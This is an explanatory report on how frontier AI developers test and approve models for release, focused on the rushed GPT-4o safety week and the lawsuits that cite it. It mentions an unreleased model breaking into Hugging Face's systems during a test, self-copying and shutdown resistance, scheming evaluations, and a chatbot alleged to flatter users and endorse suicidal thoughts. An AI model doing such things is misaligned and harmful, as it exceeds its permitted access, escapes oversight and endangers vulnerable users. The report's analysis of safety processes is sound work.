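# Compressed safety testing before AI launches, and what records would show about how the risk was weighed

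## How a frontier AI model is tested and approved for release

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. In late 2026, the term covers the newest versions of OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google DeepMind's Gemini. Before a developer releases such a model to the public, its staff test the model's capabilities and behavior, build protections where the results show they are needed, and ask someone senior to approve the launch. Since 2024, journalists and former employees have reported that some developers gave this work less time, effort or scope than they had planned, or than it needed, because a launch date was close. How much this "compressed testing" matters depends largely on which step lost time.

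Developers set most of the procedure. Each of the three companies has published a safety framework that states which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what safeguards those abilities require. The frameworks are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. The rules change often. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, and OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

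### From checkpoint to release candidate

Training a large model takes weeks or months, and engineers save copies, called checkpoints, along the way. The model first goes through a long phase of learning from text, images and sound. Shorter rounds of "post-training" then shape how it answers and what it refuses. Each round produces a new checkpoint, so testers may spend months on versions that customers never use.

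OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) describes this process for one model, mainly for its voice features, which OpenAI released after the text features of May 2024. The company recruited more than 100 outside testers for red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a model behave harmfully so the developer can find its weaknesses first. Ten started in early March 2024 on checkpoints still in development. Thirty then tested checkpoints with early protections, and 65 tested later checkpoints and release candidates. In the last phase, 65 testers used the final candidates through the iPhone app, as a customer would. The red teaming ran until late June.

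OpenAI used the red teamers' findings in its evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. For instance, in rare cases the model began imitating the user's voice. OpenAI added a separate program that compares the output with a list of approved voices and ends the conversation if the voice matches none of them, then measured how often the program caught the fault.

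The same card has scores for an early version of GPT-4o and for the deployed one. The early version refused 83% of the requests to identify a speaker that it should have refused, and the deployed version refused 98%. On questions about a speaker's personal traits, correct responses rose from 60% to 84%. Because scores can shift this much, a result from one checkpoint is only provisional evidence about the next. Further training can also undo a protection, and staff would learn of it only by running the test again.

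### Automated tests, deep dives and safeguards

The order of steps is fairly definite for catastrophic risks. Under OpenAI's framework, every model it covers goes through automated evaluations before release, and staff decide in advance which scores would signal a dangerous level of ability. They try to measure the most a determined attacker could get out of the model, so they test it at its strongest settings, with the best supporting software available, and in a version that almost never refuses, which may have to be a separate copy. OpenAI still treats the results of any single round as a lower bound on what users may later get out of the model.

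The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of OpenAI leaders that reviews the evidence and advises on whether the safeguards suffice. The group compares the model with two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route. In biology, this means giving a novice meaningful help in making a known threat. The "Critical" threshold applies if the model creates a new kind of route to severe harm, with no ready precedent. If the automated results leave the group unsure, it can ask for a "deep dive", which may involve expert red teaming, outside evaluators or laboratory studies.

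A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at Critical also needs them during development. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI designated Astra as its first model to reach Critical, for cyberattack. OpenAI had said in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level, but it announced the rewrite only after concluding that Astra might already have reached it.

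Safeguards need their own tests. OpenAI's staff list the ways severe harm could happen, match each to a safeguard, and record in a Safeguards Report how well the safeguard works and what risk remains. Much of the evidence comes from people trying to get past the safeguards. Anthropic pays outsiders for successful attacks on the filters that block help with biological weapons. In October 2026, it reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it had met its goal of having an automated attack method at least as good as all those outsiders combined.

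Independent testers may take part at several points, though in the 2025 framework OpenAI promises them only where it thinks a release warrants it and only "when available and feasible". Its practice has since gone somewhat further. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) examine model behaviour, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

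Finally, the company publishes a document on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic call it a "system card", and Google calls it a "model card". Under OpenAI's framework, it should cover the scope of testing, the results in each tracked category and the reasons for release, but the company may redact or summarise. Readers outside OpenAI therefore get a summary of the reports that its Safety Advisory Group saw.

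### Where a fixed launch date bites

Before the final checkpoint exists, a developer can work out how someone might misuse the model, build the automated tests, hire red teamers and agree terms with outside evaluators. It can also red-team early checkpoints, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Some safeguards are separate programs that screen users' inputs and the model's answers, and testers can attack those while the model is still in training. OpenAI's rules also call for staff to begin work on safeguards as soon as a model looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding.

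Other steps require the final candidate. Someone has to run the automated tests on it, check that the protections still hold, write up the results and give the reviewers time to read them. These steps also have to be done in order. The Safety Advisory Group normally sees the automated results before it asks for a deep dive, so this kind of test, the slowest on the list, starts late in the schedule.

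Suppose a plan allows six weeks between the final checkpoint and the launch, but training runs four weeks late and the launch date doesn't move. The steps that need the final checkpoint must then fit into two weeks. The team can run tests in parallel, release to a small group first, or rely on results from an earlier checkpoint and argue that little has changed since. OpenAI's rules leave some room for the last option. They ordinarily call for no additional safety measures on a model that OpenAI has fine-tuned or compressed from one already found to be below High, unless there is reason to expect a significant jump in ability.

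Anthropic has acknowledged that a tight deadline can make an evaluation worse. In an October 2024 entry in its safety policy's change log, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished a round of evaluations three days after its own three-month deadline. Anthropic says the extra days let its teams draw out the model's abilities better, and it then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". The overrun was small, and the deadline came from the safety policy rather than a product launch.

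During 2026 the companies also began to require checks earlier in a model's development. In July an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test. OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on that model because, as chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained in Constantin's report, the company had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI had therefore based its level of monitoring on a judgement of the model's abilities made before the tests were complete.

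OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to outsiders. A model and its safeguards must now pass a safety review before moving to each next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, and alerts from employees' use inform the decision on public release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also has a section on the review before a model's internal use. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argues for structured safety documents before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues. It hopes these will eventually become safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that aviation and nuclear power use.

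Earlier review gates spread the work out, which should make the final weeks less rushed. They also mean that more reviews could come under schedule pressure.

### Catastrophic harm and everyday harm

This procedure applies to a narrow class of dangers. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. It lists models that act for long periods without direction, or that copy themselves and resist shutdown, separately as subjects for further research. Anthropic's policy also concentrates on catastrophic risk, and the company addresses other concerns through its usage policy and its research on social effects.

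Harms such as a chatbot encouraging a user's self-harm, or a lonely person coming to depend on one, fall far below those thresholds. Developers do test for them. For example, the GPT-4o red teamers covered self-harm and "anthropomorphism", users' tendency to treat the model as a person. But no threshold in the Preparedness Framework stops a release on those grounds.

The risk categories in OpenAI's framework have also changed. In 2024 persuasion was one of four, and it was GPT-4o's highest-scoring category, at borderline medium. The rules then permitted release at medium or below. The 2025 version removed persuasion and left it to usage rules and investigations of misuse. OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, brings back "harmful manipulation" as a category, meaning influence operations and election interference. OpenAI calls its approach to this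 category exploratory and expects monitoring after release to help more than testing before it.

Different people may be responsible for the two kinds of test, since the same document lists Head of Preparedness and Head of Safety Systems as separate posts. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, and the company's reply that the team remains.

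A company can therefore truthfully report that it completed every evaluation its framework requires, even if it cut short its tests for everyday harm. A claim that safety testing was or wasn't rushed is hard to interpret unless it is clear which kind of testing is meant.

### Who decides

At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates decides whether to release a model, delay it or release it with limits. The 2025 framework makes that person responsible for "accepting any residual risks". The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. Company leaders appoint its members for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above company leaders, and the board can reverse their decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, records that the committee's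 chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the committee had twice formally requested a delay. In earlier years, a Deployment Safety Board run jointly by OpenAI and Microsoft also reviewed models before release.

Anthropic's early rules required it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. Under the versions in force from October 2024 to February 2026, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. The February 2026 rewrite relies more on judgement. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports stating whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks, and says it cannot commit alone to the standards it recommends for the whole industry. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside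 trustees who elect members of Anthropic's board, can request external review of those reports and must approve the reviewers, but neither power lets it veto a launch.

The company can also stop when its policy does not require it to, and it has done so. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models, a decision announced by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. OpenAI has likewise withheld models that did not yet meet its safety standards, GPT-6.1 Astra among them.

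At Google DeepMind, a corporate governance body makes the decision instead of a named executive. Under the 2025 versions of the company's framework, a model that reaches a "critical capability level" needs a safety case, and the company can put the model into general release only after that body finds the case adequate.

Under each company's rules, a person or committee approves the release of a model that comes near the dangerous thresholds, and the recent pauses are evidence that companies can delay a release. An approval alone is little evidence of what the approver knew. When a developer cuts testing short, someone with the authority to wait may have known what was missing and accepted the risk, or the testing may have ended because the launch date had arrived and nobody asked what was missing.

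## The May 2024 release of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, with text output but not yet the voice mode. The launch was the company's first big chance to apply its then-new Preparedness Framework. Two months later, *The Washington Post* reported that staff had rushed the tests the framework called for. Lawyers have since based lawsuits partly on that story and added serious claims that the newspaper did not print.

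### One week of tests

The Post based its account, which the Sun Journal reprinted, on three people familiar with the matter who asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. They said OpenAI's leaders had set a launch date in May, and some members of the safety team felt pressure to speed through the tests to meet it. Testers fitted the evaluations into a single week, although employees complained. Before testing began, OpenAI had invited staff to a party to celebrate the model. One of the three said OpenAI had planned the party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch" and that "we basically failed at the process."

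OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. Another anonymous source, a representative of the preparedness team responsible for the catastrophic-risk tests, agreed that the evaluations had taken place in one week. He said that was enough time to complete them, but conceded that the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was not the best way to work.

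The one-week figure is about as well supported as a fact from unnamed sources can be, since OpenAI's critics and its own representative both gave it. Whether a week was enough is much less clear. The story has no figure for how long the team had expected to have, and no list of tests it dropped or shortened. The two sides may also have meant different things by enough time, since a team can get a score for every test on its list and still lack the time to check or follow up on odd results.

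The party is weaker evidence than the quotation makes it sound. OpenAI's people did not deny it in the story, but the employees who complained also expected the model to pass, so the early invitation mainly shows that the leaders expected the same. It would be stronger evidence if the launch would have gone ahead unchanged whatever the tests found, but the preparedness representative said a bad result could have changed it.

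### The fallback plan

The representative told the Post that in April 2024 he realised the time for testing would be tight and spoke with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. They agreed that if the evaluations turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

He said the team also began "dry runs" a few weeks before the launch so that it could start testing as soon as it had the model. By his account, it booked human evaluators in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results.

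If this account is right, at least one person saw about a month ahead that testing time would be short, raised it with an executive and arranged an alternative. The phrase "one week" understates the work, because weeks of preparation came before it. The dry runs suggest that the team was ready to test and lost time waiting for the final version of the model.

Under this plan, OpenAI would launch a version of GPT-4o in either outcome, and the representative did not mention delay as an option. The fallback could help only if the team found a warning sign within the week, in one of the areas it was testing. Even with the fallback, the Safety Advisory Group still had to hurry.

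Only the representative has vouched for the fallback plan. The Post printed no comment from Murati and quoted no document, though an email or minutes from April 2024 could confirm it. The representative's account calls for caution because he was defending his own team's work, but he also volunteered that the team had said afterwards, "Let's not do it again," and Held told the newspaper that OpenAI would allocate more time in future. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, complained in the same story that outsiders have "no meaningful assurances" that companies follow their internal policies. The fallback plan is a good example, since nobody outside OpenAI could check it.

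### The dates in the system card

OpenAI published its system card for GPT-4o on 8 August 2024, almost three months after the launch and a few weeks after the Post's story. According to the card, outside red teaming ran from early March to late June, so it began about ten weeks before the launch and continued for about six weeks after it.

These dates are compatible with the Post's account of a single week of testing because the two accounts concern different tests. The week was for the Preparedness evaluations, which test for catastrophic risk. The red teamers concentrated on speech, which OpenAI did not yet offer to users in May. Held had told the Post that the company withheld some multimedia features to continue its safety work, and red teaming an unreleased voice mode in June is consistent with that explanation. The late dates are therefore not evidence that OpenAI released a feature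 before testing it.

They also don't show how well OpenAI had tested the text features that it did release. The company does not date the four phases of red teaming, so readers cannot tell how much of the work was done by 13 May. Millions of people could use the text and image features straight away. OpenAI states briefly in a footnote that it found no risks from these beyond those in its earlier cards for GPT-4 and GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that could read images.

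OpenAI writes that it ran evaluations for catastrophic risks throughout training, "including a final sweep before model launch". It does not mention there how long the sweep took, or that its own team had found the timing tight. The sweep was presumably the week of testing that the Post described.

Most of the results were well short of dangerous levels. Testers gave the model 172 tasks from hacking competitions, with ten attempts at each. It solved 19% of those at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level. In 100 trials of the tasks a model would need to copy itself and gather resources, it completed some steps but never a whole task. OpenAI rated the biological risk low. Only text persuasion was rated "medium", and it barely reached that level. The model's articles and chatbots were no more persuasive than professional human writing overall, but they were more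 persuasive in three of twelve comparisons.

With margins like these, a hurried test of hacking or self-copying would probably have given the same result as a slow one. A little more work on persuasion might have moved the score between low and medium, but the rules allowed release at either level. The rush therefore probably made no difference to the formal result, though this conclusion needs some care because OpenAI does not separate the results it had on 13 May from those that came later. At least one study could not have fitted into the week, because OpenAI measured how persuasive the voice mode was by surveying more than 3,800 people and then asking them again a week later.

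Two outside groups also tested the model only after the text launch, so their results could not have informed the decision to launch it. METR, which measures what AI models can do on their own, gave GPT-4o 86 long tasks and found no significant increase in ability over GPT-4. Apollo Research tested for the skills a model would need to scheme against its overseers and thought GPT-4o was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming.

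The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the Preparedness results and recommended the overall rating of "medium", but OpenAI doesn't say when the review took place, so readers can't tell from the card how long the group had. The card also isn't a reliable guide to the exact scores that anyone saw in May, because OpenAI published two versions, both dated 8 August, with different figures for the share of answers that were not unsafe. The figures are 95% for text and 93% for audio in the PDF, and 99% and 100% on OpenAI's web page.

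### What the lawsuits took from the press, and what they added

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists claims of wrongful death, product liability and negligence. In October the family's lawyers amended the suit to allege intentional misconduct instead of reckless indifference, which could raise the damages, according to Ostrovsky's *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims* (2025). The family now has to prove that OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them.

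That gives the launch of GPT-4o a larger part in the case. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* devotes a section to it, titled "The Seven-Day Safety Review That Failed Adam". Much of the section restates the Post's reporting, sometimes in firmer terms than the Post used.

| The lawyers' version | The Post's version |
|---|---|
| "An OpenAI employee" made the remark about the party. | One of three "people familiar with the matter" made it. |
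| Several employees reported being "dismayed" at the treatment of their "vaunted new preparedness protocol". | The newspaper used these words itself, to describe how many employees felt. |
| After the launch, research engineer William Saunders revealed a pattern of rushed safety work. | Saunders had resigned in February 2024, three months before the launch. |
| The launch "triggered an immediate exodus", in which chief scientist Ilya Sutskever left the next day. | Sutskever had been absent from the company since Altman's return as chief executive in November 2023. |

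Saunders could still be right about a general pattern, but he had left before the week in question. Jan Leike is a better witness to the mood inside the company. He co-led the team working on risks from far more advanced AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In that remark he was describing OpenAI's culture, and he did not mention the GPT-4o tests.

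The lawyers also make three claims about the launch that are not in the Post's story. The first is that Altman learned in spring 2024 that Google would present its new Gemini model on 14 May, and moved the launch of GPT-4o from later in the year to the day before Google's event. They cite no source. The dates fit and the motive is plausible, but launching a day before a rival doesn't prove that OpenAI had planned a later date. The Post reported only that OpenAI's leaders had chosen a date in May.

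Edelson PC also alleges that OpenAI compressed "months of planned safety evaluation" into one week, "according to reports". The Post reported the one week but not how long the testing was planned to take. Jay Edelson repeated the allegation in an interview with Ostrovsky. The cut would be very large if a test plan from early 2024 showed months of work, but much smaller if the plan had allowed two or three weeks.

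The most serious addition is the allegation that Altman "personally overruled" safety staff who wanted more time for red teaming. If true, he chose the tight schedule after hearing the objection. The lawyers make this claim in a single sentence and don't name the staff, give a date or describe what Altman said. Apart from the parents' own experience, they plead the whole complaint "upon information and belief", which means they believe the facts are true but are not vouching for them from personal knowledge. They also sue ten unnamed employees for allegedly taking part in the decision and promise to add the names when they learn them. The Post's three critics had good reason to mention an order from Altman, but the newspaper didn't report that any of them did.

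The Florida Attorney General's Office tells the same story in almost the same words in its *Complaint* (2026), which accuses OpenAI of breaking the state's consumer protection law. Its lawyers cite a July 2024 article in the online magazine *Futurism* for the remark about the party. They cite *The New Yorker* and testimony from *Musk v. Altman* for other claims about Altman, but give no source for the claim that he overruled staff. In the Raine complaint, OpenAI had "planned" months of testing, while the Florida lawyers write that the model "required" them. They also state flatly that the rushed review led Sutskever and Leike to leave.

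The first passage gives no source for its claim about Altman, and the second is a near copy, so it adds little support. Florida's lawyers may have evidence that they have not shown.

The eight states that sued on 14 October 2026 make a broader charge, which *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) summarises as going from one model release to the next with insufficient safety testing, despite warnings from whistleblowers. Their main claim is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separately, but they share the same counsel and large parts of the text, so here too the eight complaints should not count as eight independent findings.

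### OpenAI's defence and the state of the cases

In its November 2025 court response to the Raine family, OpenAI argued that the teenager's misuse of ChatGPT had caused his actions, as Kang (2025) reports in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*. *OpenAI Disputes Liability in Teen Suicide Case*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, adds that OpenAI pointed to more than 100 "crisis prompts" in the chats and to risk factors that predated his use of the product. The company also invoked Section 230, a US law that protects online services from liability for content that others provide, and gave the court the full transcripts under seal.

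If a court accepts these arguments about cause and legal immunity, it may never have to decide whether OpenAI tested GPT-4o properly. The company's fullest public answer about the testing is still the one it gave the Post in 2024. Altman has defended the company's general approach. Edelson PC quotes him as arguing at a conference in April 2025 that OpenAI learns to build safe systems by releasing them and getting feedback "while the stakes are relatively low". This argument has some force for faults that appear only in wide use, but it is weaker when a user is in crisis, because the stakes for that user are already high.

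OpenAI's reply to the eight states was mainly about children. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, listed parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

Meanwhile, the number of private suits has grown. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes a San Francisco court's February 2026 order to coordinate twelve cases. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* identifies GPT-4o as the product they have in common. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reported that there were about two dozen suits by July and that plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more. Lawyers filed four more in October on behalf of people who say OpenAI's products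 harmed them or their families.

The reported rulings so far are procedural and don't address the quality of the tests. Besides the coordination order, a federal judge refused in April 2026 to halt a related case, *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation*, because he doubted the state proceedings would resolve everything in it (Daily Journal, 2026). On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described families who were still waiting to learn whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible. Lawsuits can force a company to hand over internal documents through discovery, but neither the Raine nor the Florida lawyers cite an internal OpenAI document in their passages on the test week.

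### From catastrophic risk to a user in crisis

The compressed tests covered hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the model's ability to act alone, but not self-harm. So even if everything in the Post's story is true and OpenAI needed a month for work it did in a week, three more weeks would not necessarily have protected Adam Raine.

OpenAI's persuasion test measured whether the model could shift people's political opinions, which is different from the harms alleged in the private suits. The plaintiffs in the coordinated cases allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. In a separate suit that Fortune (2025) covered, the heirs of a Connecticut woman allege that it intensified her son's paranoia before he killed her. More time for the Preparedness tests would have meant more hacking tasks and more surveys of voters.

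So the lawyers need another link between the rush and the harm. Edelson PC points to the Model Spec, the rules for how OpenAI's models should behave, which the company published on 8 May 2024, five days before the launch. Under earlier guidelines, ChatGPT was supposed to refuse requests for self-harm content. The new rules told it to give people in distress room to talk, offer crisis resources, and avoid encouraging or enabling self-harm, but not to change the subject or leave the conversation. The lawyers allege that the early launch left too little time to find the contradictions between these rules and a further instruction to "assume best intentions".

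A deadline could have affected ordinary users in this way, but the lawyers offer no evidence that the launch date shortened the drafting. Elsewhere in the same complaint, they call the change intentional and say that OpenAI made it to keep users engaged. The two accounts describe different faults, though both may be partly true. More time might have caught the contradictions if they were a mistake made in haste, but it would not have changed behaviour that OpenAI wanted.

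Later events also weaken the link. In February 2025 OpenAI revised the Model Spec again and left self-harm out of its list of disallowed content, while keeping the rule against encouraging it. The family's lawyers say Adam's use of ChatGPT rose steeply after this change. The revision came nine months after GPT-4o's release, so the rush to beat Google cannot explain it.

There is better evidence that OpenAI knew of a related risk and had not resolved it. In the August 2024 card, OpenAI reported that some early testers used language that might suggest a bond with the model. It called these cases apparently benign but wanted "continued investigation" of what might happen over longer periods. It also warned that a model that remembers details about a user could lead to over-reliance. Adam began using ChatGPT in September 2024. He died eleven months after the launch, when the May 2024 deadline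 was no longer a reason to leave that investigation undone.

### One prompt or a long conversation

In August 2025, OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5, a successor to GPT-4o. Citing that card, Edelson PC reports in the Raine complaint that GPT-4o scored 100% in the category "self-harm/instructions" when tested with single prompts, but 73.5% in conversations with several turns. The lawyers infer that in 2024 OpenAI had tested the model's safety almost entirely with single prompts, creating an illusion of perfect scores.

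If they are right, the main fault lies in the test's design. If the model already handles single prompts perfectly, a month of testing it on them will produce the same perfect score. The team has to test something else, such as whether the model still behaves well after a long exchange with someone in distress.

The gap between the scores is limited evidence. It measures the effect of longer conversations only if the two sets of questions were otherwise equally hard, and the lawyers don't show that they were. OpenAI also changed GPT-4o after the launch, including an update in April 2025 that made it overly supportive, so the 2025 scores may not be for the version released in May 2024. The longer test conversations also had only several turns, far fewer than the conversations at issue. The lawyers count more than 650 messages a day at the height of Adam's use.

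The inference about 2024 also goes somewhat too far. According to the GPT-4o card, red teamers held multi-turn conversations from the second phase onwards, and self-harm was one of their topics. OpenAI therefore tested more than single prompts, at least informally. But this work was mainly about voice, an unknown share of it came after the launch, and exploratory conversations don't produce a failure rate to weigh before approving a release.

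A deadline can still affect how a team designs its tests. Writing realistic conversations and judging the answers takes time, so a team in a hurry tends to reuse tests it already has. For the voice mode, OpenAI disclosed that it reused existing sets of text questions by converting them to speech. It may also have reused existing tests for self-harm in text, though nobody has produced evidence that it did.

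On the day the Raines first sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards can become "less reliable in long interactions", and wrote that it had learned this "over time". The family's lawyers don't claim to know when. They allege that the company either found the weakness during the shortened tests and released the model anyway, or discovered it in the months that followed and kept the product on the market. In the second case, the tests missed the problem, and the launch date would be to blame if OpenAI had planned to test long conversations about self-harm and then dropped the test to save time. Neither the Raine nor the Florida lawyers point to such a plan.

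## When shorter testing is weaker testing

Testing counts as compressed only if a launch date caused it to get less time, effort or scope than the developer planned or the model's risks call for. A team that finishes in two days because it has built better tools hasn't compressed its testing, and neither has a team that does little work for reasons unrelated to a launch. In a June 2025 report, METR, the research group that also tested GPT-4o, said it had spent roughly one workday per model drawing out what several DeepSeek and Qwen models could do as agents. It warned that better supporting software might get much more out of them. This testing was thin, but METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists it as done without any company's involvement, so no developer's deadline was to blame.

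### What can run short

Companies and testers usually disclose the length of testing in calendar days, which can greatly overstate the time available for work. METR published a log of its two-week evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November and another on 7 November, and learned on the 11th that the second one was final. On the 12th it learned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that it should ideally run its evaluations again. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on the 14th, two days after the bug warning. All the published results for the final checkpoint date from after that warning.

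Tester hours are a separate measure from the length of the test period, since ten people can do more in a week than one person can. The range of risks covered is also separate, and GPT-4o's test week did not cover self-harm. The tested checkpoint may also differ from the released model, in which case even careful testing produces good evidence about a different version from the one people will use.

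The last two measures concern the time left after testing. Reviewers need time to read the results, and engineers need time to fix what the testers found and have them test again. A developer can keep its full testing period and still lose the benefit if too little time follows it, because a fault found the night before a launch is hard to fix in time.

### Three baselines

Whether testing was "shorter" depends on the comparison. The developer's own plan is the most direct baseline, because a cut from four planned weeks to one shows how much testing time was lost to the launch date. But developers seldom publish their test plans, and a plan can be written around the launch date from the start. If a team planned only one week of testing to meet that date, and got it, a comparison with the plan would show no cut.

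Past practice is easier to check, but whether testing has become shorter depends on which earlier launch is the comparison. The blogger miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the access times that developers and testers have disclosed. Miclchen used an AI model for the research and spot-checked the results. In September 2024 METR had six days with o1-preview, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, and could not confidently put an upper limit on its abilities. METR had 15 days, by OpenAI's count, with o3, a stronger successor released in April 2025. That is more than twice as long as it had with o1-preview, but a small fraction of the time OpenAI took with GPT-4, for which it began recruiting outside experts about seven months before the launch.

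The third baseline is how much testing the risk requires, which depends on how much is new about the model and how close it may be to a dangerous threshold. A short test may have been enough for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person about 2 hours 40 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. Even an aggressive projection six months ahead stayed below 20 hours, which METR still considered too low for the catastrophes it was assessing. With that much margin, a somewhat inaccurate measurement would not have changed the conclusion.

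Anthropic makes a related argument in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. It describes the model as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already released and judged to pose very low alignment risk. Relying on this comparison is a reasonable way to save effort, provided that the earlier judgement was sound and the new model doesn't misbehave in ways that have little to do with ability.

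OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the safeguard testing for GPT-5.6, from July 2026, as more intensive than for any earlier release, so the testing was not compressed by the standard of past practice. Government testers still broke the safeguards in every round they ran. A more capable model may need more testing than even this increase provided.

### The Financial Times report

The best-known claim that OpenAI's testing shrank comes from the *Financial Times*, which reported in April 2025 that the company had cut safety testing from months to days. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). They said that staff and outside groups had recently had just days to evaluate new models, with fewer resources and less time to reduce the risks they found. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests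 in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and quotes a current tester who called the change "reckless". Many outlets repeated the story, including Semafor in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), but they all relied on the *Financial Times* article, so their reports are not independent evidence.

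The accounts of eight people are good evidence that testers had less time than they used to. The ratio of six months to a few days is less reliable, because the two figures probably measure different things. Six months covers the whole effort on GPT-4, while "days" seems to be the time particular teams had with a nearly finished model. GPT-4o had about ten weeks by the first measure and one week by the second.

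One detail about GPT-4 suggests that the length of testing itself matters. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* says that testers discovered dangerous capabilities only after two months of work. At the same pace, a test lasting a few days would have missed them. Testers now have better tools and know where to look, so they might find the same capabilities much sooner, but that helps less with new kinds of danger.

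Two of the complaints were about scope and checkpoints. On scope, The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* explains that OpenAI had committed to testing specially trained versions of its models. For these tests, staff give a model extra training, for instance on specialist biological material, to learn what a determined misuser might get from it. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. In its safety report on o3-mini, OpenAI gave such a result for GPT-4o but none for the newer models.

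OpenAI released o3 five days after the story. The system card describes tests on versions with custom training, such as one that almost never refuses. This answers part of the complaint. Testing a model that doesn't refuse shows what it can already do, but that model hasn't had the specialist training, so the test could still underestimate what a well-equipped attacker would achieve.

A former technical employee called it bad practice to test one version and release another, and OpenAI replied that the versions were nearly identical. In the o3 card, OpenAI reports that it ran automated evaluations throughout training and again on the launch candidates. METR, however, evaluated earlier checkpoints. If late training changed something that only METR's tests could detect, the final automated run would not have caught it. GPT-4o's refusal scores changed considerably between versions, so the similarity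 between the tested and released versions needs to be measured each time.

OpenAI's main defence was automation. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. If machines can do in a day what took people a month, fewer days of testing need not mean weaker tests. This argument holds for some tests, and a short calculation below shows which.

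### How long outside testers had

Outside testers are the best source on how long testing lasted, because they sometimes publish dates. They include METR, Apollo Research, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), its American counterpart CAISI, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risk. The question of how much time is enough is partly settled. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) cites the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations.

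| Model and release | Outside tester | Reported time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in a single week | miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days by OpenAI's count, three weeks by METR's | OpenAI, miclchen |
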